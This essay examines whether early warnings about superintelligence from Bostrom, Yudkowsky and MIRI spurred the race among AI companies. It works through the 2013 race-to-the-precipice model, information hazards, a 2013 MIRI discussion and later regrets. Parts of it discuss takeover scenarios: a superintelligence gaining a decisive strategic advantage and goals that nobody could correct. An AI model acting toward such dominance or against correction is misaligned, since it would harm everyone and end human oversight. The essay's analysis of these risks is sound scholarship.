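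Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race. In both cases, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, and conclude that they should go faster. The motives differ, and a company that did spend its lead on safety might leave the world better off than one that didn't. But its rivals can't see its motives, only that it is speeding up, so they have the same reason to speed up.

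## Whether the authors foresaw a race, and whether silence would have been better

Bostrom foresaw a race to build AI and wrote about its dangers before OpenAI existed. In 2013 he and two colleagues published a mathematical model of such a race. It is less clear whether he or Yudkowsky expected their own warnings to attract competitors. If they could have known, they might have done better to keep quiet or to warn people in some other way.

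### A lead large enough to decide everything

*Superintelligence* argues that whether any project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, depends largely on how fast AI improves. If an AI went from human ability to superintelligence within weeks, a lead of a few months would be enough, because the leader would finish before anyone else had properly started. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it side by side, even if the leader were four years ahead, as the United States was when it tested its first atomic bomb before the Soviet Union.

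America was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use that advantage to conquer the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be less likely to hold back, since it would have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain governments.

Bostrom took all this as a reason not to race. A project that hurries may build a machine with faulty goals that nobody, including the winners, could correct. He wanted developers to collaborate, and to build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals.

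A reader who also believes that the machine will probably do what its builders want can reach the opposite conclusion. The people who win the race would then have enormous power, so anyone who distrusts the current leader has a strong reason to overtake it. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, while announcing an aim very like Bostrom's principle.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They reject this case, partly because they think its supporters may overestimate what the winner gains, and partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so a company cannot treat its rival's speed as fixed.

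### The race model of 2013

For *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, which the model draws at random from between 0 and a number µ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so:

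Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

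Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By cutting its safety level slightly, a team becomes more likely to win, and for each unit of safety it gives up, this is worth (safety × e)/µ. But it would have won anyway with a probability of 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

Safety = µ / (e × n)

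Risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

If the first formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and e both equal to 1. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of building a working AI. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI would work only nine times in ten, but its overall chance of building a working AI still rises, to about 54%. The other team has the same reason to cut. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut would lower either team's chance of building a working AI. By then that chance is only 25% for each team, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

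Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ still at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
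| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them raise the risk here. The risk also rises when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front.

Adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be so capable that it doesn't need to take risks.

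Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Two years later, Musk and Altman did nearly the opposite when they founded a second team because they distrusted the first. In this model, a lone developer has no reason to cut safety, so adding a second team raises the risk from zero to 50% in the example above.

But the model starts with a race already under way, so it cannot show whether a warning would attract new teams. It also assumes that every team understands the danger. A team unaware of the danger would take no precautions, which makes disaster certain if that team wins. So in this model a warning helps if the teams were going to race anyway, but may do harm if it turns one team into two.

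The finding about knowledge is a poor argument for keeping quiet about the danger, because it concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. The nearest real equivalent to sharing that knowledge is a company showing off its progress, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. Commercial chatbots partly support this, because customers dislike a product that ignores their instructions. The objection is weaker for faults that appear only once a machine is very powerful.

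*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race with real people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as taste for risk. This supports the idea that competition makes people less cautious, but the players risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt people outside the race.

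### What Bostrom thought people should keep to themselves

Bostrom had also considered the risks of spreading true information, which he called "information hazards" in a 2011 paper titled *Information Hazards*. The danger can lie in details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission. Drawing attention to something already public can also be dangerous if it helps a person who wants to do harm pick that option out from many others.

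For example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

A public warning about superintelligence can draw attention in the same way. Bostrom therefore already had the concept he needed to foresee the problem when he published *Superintelligence* three years later. He also had reason to doubt that silence would work, since he thought clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire by suggesting that it is valuable.

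Bostrom returned to the subject after OpenAI's launch, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, but thought that sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors just as AI became dangerous. A developer six months ahead can spend five months on safety checks and still finish first. If publishing its work reduces the lead to one month, the same checks would make it lose the race.

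### The conversation of October 2013

Some of the people who later shaped the race discussed these questions on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, met Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there; and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript, in which Muehlhauser mentions that he is starting a reading group for a nearly complete draft of *Superintelligence*.

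Yudkowsky's main plan was for MIRI to gather researchers and "just go do it", rather than to warn people, because he thought civilisation was failing to deal with the problem. Karnofsky told him the problem was too big for a small team and needed an academic field the size of string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find that approach more attractive if he could see how everyone could learn to build a safe AI without somebody learning to build an AGI five years earlier.

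Muehlhauser said they worried about working in the open because people could use knowledge about safe AI to build AGI, and somebody would. Yudkowsky guessed that only 10% of the work concerned the machine's goals, and that the other 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. If so, most of any published method for making safe AI would explain how to build AI.

Amodei also said that he and others were trying to make science more honest, and that he had heard Yudkowsky say this might be harmful, because it could speed up AI more than it sped up work on safety. Yudkowsky replied that the argument was harder to make about scientific debates in particular, but that he had lately felt ambivalent about news of academic growth.

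They disagreed most about how the public and politicians would react. Karnofsky expected serious cooperation once people recognised that a technology was dangerous. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would now act on a letter like the one Szilard and Einstein got to President Roosevelt. He thought well-known AI researchers might get a $100 million project if they made a fuss about needing AI to fight terrorists, but he was less sure that anyone could explain safe AI to politicians. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

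In his guess about the $100 million project, Yudkowsky anticipated how people with money and power would receive part of his own message. They would understand that AI was important more readily than how to make it safe. Eighteen months later Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, and he had a laboratory before he obtained any regulation.

But the group discussed the danger that technical knowledge would leak. OpenAI's founders did not need MIRI's methods, and the warnings gave them a reason to start. Yudkowsky also did not foresee the technology that would drive the race. He said that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. He also said a dangerous AGI project might come 30 years later. Someone who expects a race to be that far off has less reason to worry that talking about it will start one.

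### Early objections to OpenAI

Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI in his 2015 essay *Should AI Be Open?*, arguing that if everybody has access to the latest designs, the most careless person in the world sets the pace. He accepted that openness would be useful if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because it would stop a single owner from becoming too powerful. In spring 2016, Bostrom told Wired that if a button could do bad things to the world, "you don't want to give it to everyone".

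Both criticised OpenAI's plan to share its work. Ben Hoffman, another blogger in the community around LessWrong, objected to OpenAI's existence. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017), he wrote that DeepMind had once had a large enough lead to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous, and that a credible competitor close behind would make this harder.

Hoffman also described how two well-meaning teams could speed up a race between them. One team fears that the other will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety steps to finish first. The other notices the rush and hurries too, because it trusts itself more than its rival.

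Hoffman thought it more likely that neither company's research had much to do with superintelligence. In that case OpenAI would do harm by absorbing money and attention that should have gone to long-term safety research. Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI more than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI and two similar organisations combined. Hoffman said he had spoken to many people who worried about AI and could find nobody who would personally defend OpenAI as originally conceived.

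OpenAI's later success with GPT-3 and its successors counts against the possibility he thought more likely, and makes his argument about racing more relevant. That argument depends on DeepMind using its lead well, which is uncertain, because Google owned it and the promised oversight committee came to nothing. It also assumes that no other serious competitor would have appeared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Very few had close to DeepMind's funding, so OpenAI still mattered more than you would expect from the number alone.

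These objections show that people in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circle recognised the danger early. But the circle had little influence over people who had read its books. OpenAI's founders discussed Alexander's essay within weeks of launching the organisation and carried on with their plans.

### Regrets

By 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved had ever done anything else of comparable importance. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that, on this view, the harm outweighed whatever good had come from making AI safety popular. That same year Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, passed on a suggestion from the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but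 he had not seen effective altruists give the idea much attention.

People made these criticisms at least a year before ChatGPT, so they were not simply reacting to its success.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave a milder account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They wrote that they now regard some of MIRI's effects "with ambivalence or regret", including its introduction of DeepMind's founders to their first major funder. But they added that, years before today's companies existed, MIRI's warnings were known as the ones people needed to dismiss if they wanted to build AGI.

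This is compatible with Altman's statement that Yudkowsky's ideas had drawn people in, because someone could be drawn in by some of those ideas and dismiss others. Altman and Musk accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone, but dismissed the idea that this was a reason not to build it.

Oliver Habryka wrote in 2023 that his community had had a large effect on AI timelines. He has since argued that people should count the benefits as broadly as the harms, so anyone who blames a movement for all three companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent a catastrophe. He still finds it plausible that the overall effect has been strongly negative. For future projects, he suggests asking whether they send people into jobs that reward building more powerful AI or jobs that reward helping others understand what is going on.

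A blogger who joined the effective altruism movement in about 2013 makes the most direct case for regret in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (henryaj, 2026). He compares people who worried about AI to virologists, who were right that viruses are dangerous but whose experiments, he thinks, may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. His main examples from AI are RLHF and the scaling laws, which he calls essential to building the AI that the worried people feared.

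He also compares them with Szilard, who tried secrecy before he urged America to build a bomb. With AI, henryaj writes, it is not obvious that anyone else was spending millions on training language models, or wanted to. He suggests that people should have tried secrecy first, but admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

People worried about AI built or discovered everything on his list, usually while working for an AI company. Bostrom could have published the same book even if Amodei had never trained a language model. The essay is therefore a stronger argument against building AI in the name of safety than against warning people about it. But the warnings were part of why some of these people took up AI, so the building and the warning are hard to separate completely.

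### The case for having spoken

Yudkowsky defended his warnings to Albergotti (2025), for Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, by saying that somebody "just has to say what's actually happening" and then see how the world responds. A commenter on LessWrong argued more forcefully that if telling people a machine could kill them only makes them want to build it, humanity has no way out, because people will also build it if nobody tells them.

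Silence from Bostrom and Yudkowsky also would not have stopped Ray Kurzweil and other enthusiasts from writing. Ambitious readers would still have come across the idea of superintelligence, but with less said about its dangers.

The most visible benefit of the warnings is the field of AI safety. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that the basic argument appeared mainly on mailing lists and group blogs between 2005 and 2008, and that safety research is now a thriving field. Many of its researchers disagree with MIRI about how likely disaster is, so the warnings helped to create debate as well as attract followers.

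One LessWrong commenter thinks this sped up progress by a few years, but also meant that several leading companies at least claim to take the danger seriously. He was not confident that the harm outweighed the benefit. Another, who had helped to revive LessWrong, was not willing to give up the site's whole history for five more years before AGI, but conceded that doing so might be the right choice. Both commenters belong to the community whose record they were judging.

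If other companies would have built AI without the warnings, other people might also have raised the alarm without them, which weakens Bostrom and Yudkowsky's defence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning about extinction in 2023, when they could see what language models could do. ChatGPT would probably have alarmed them even if Bostrom had never written a book, although fewer people might have been ready to help them. The warnings may therefore have brought forward both the race and the effort to make it safe.

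The answer then depends on how useful the early safety research was. In the 2013 conversation, Karnofsky argued that researchers would solve the hardest problems more easily once they had better AI to experiment on. If he was right, a year of research in 2010 was worth much less than a year now, and an early start did little to make up for losing a year at the end. Yudkowsky answered that by the time the tools were good enough, there might be no time left to use them. Later events support Karnofsky in one respect, because much of today's safety research consists of experiments on language models that did not exist in 2013. They also support Yudkowsky, because the best tools have arrived during a race.

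### What else they could have done

Complete secrecy was never possible, but MIRI tried partial secrecy. In 2018 it announced it would keep most of its new research private by default. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* understood that it had withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards, and complained that this made it hard for the public to judge whether to donate. The secrecy may have kept some useful ideas from AI companies, but it did not slow them noticeably, because they relied on larger models and more computing power, neither of which came from MIRI.

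Bostrom could have left the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the part most likely to tempt a competitor, out of his warning, but that would have badly weakened his argument. If no single project can gain such a lead, other people have a chance to contain a machine that goes wrong, and the danger looks more like that of other technologies. He could have given more space to the case against racing, but he had already devoted part of the book to it, and Musk and Altman still raced after recommending the book.

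It would have been easier to keep the warnings and refuse to help the companies. MIRI did not have to introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, and Open Philanthropy did not have to give OpenAI $30 million. Worried researchers could have turned down jobs there and said why. Hoffman was making much of this case in 2017, so it did not require hindsight. But these people would have lost whatever influence they had inside the companies and left the work to colleagues who worried less. Thiel and OpenAI's other backers might have invested anyway.

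The remaining option was to campaign openly for governments to stop or control AI, years before anyone did so on a large scale. MIRI (2025) says in its fundraising appeal that it mainly did technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and only later began warning the public. Since then it has hired staff to talk to policymakers and, according to its own history, drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

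Yudkowsky has partly conceded that he misjudged this. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for a halt to the training of more powerful AI. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the next day, explaining that he had thought the idea had no popular support until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry rather liked it.

But by then, millions of people had used ChatGPT and could see for themselves that AI was improving. In 2014, campaigners would have had little to show the public. Even Musk's public warnings that year and Altman's call for regulation in early 2015 did not persuade the American government to restrict the development of advanced AI.
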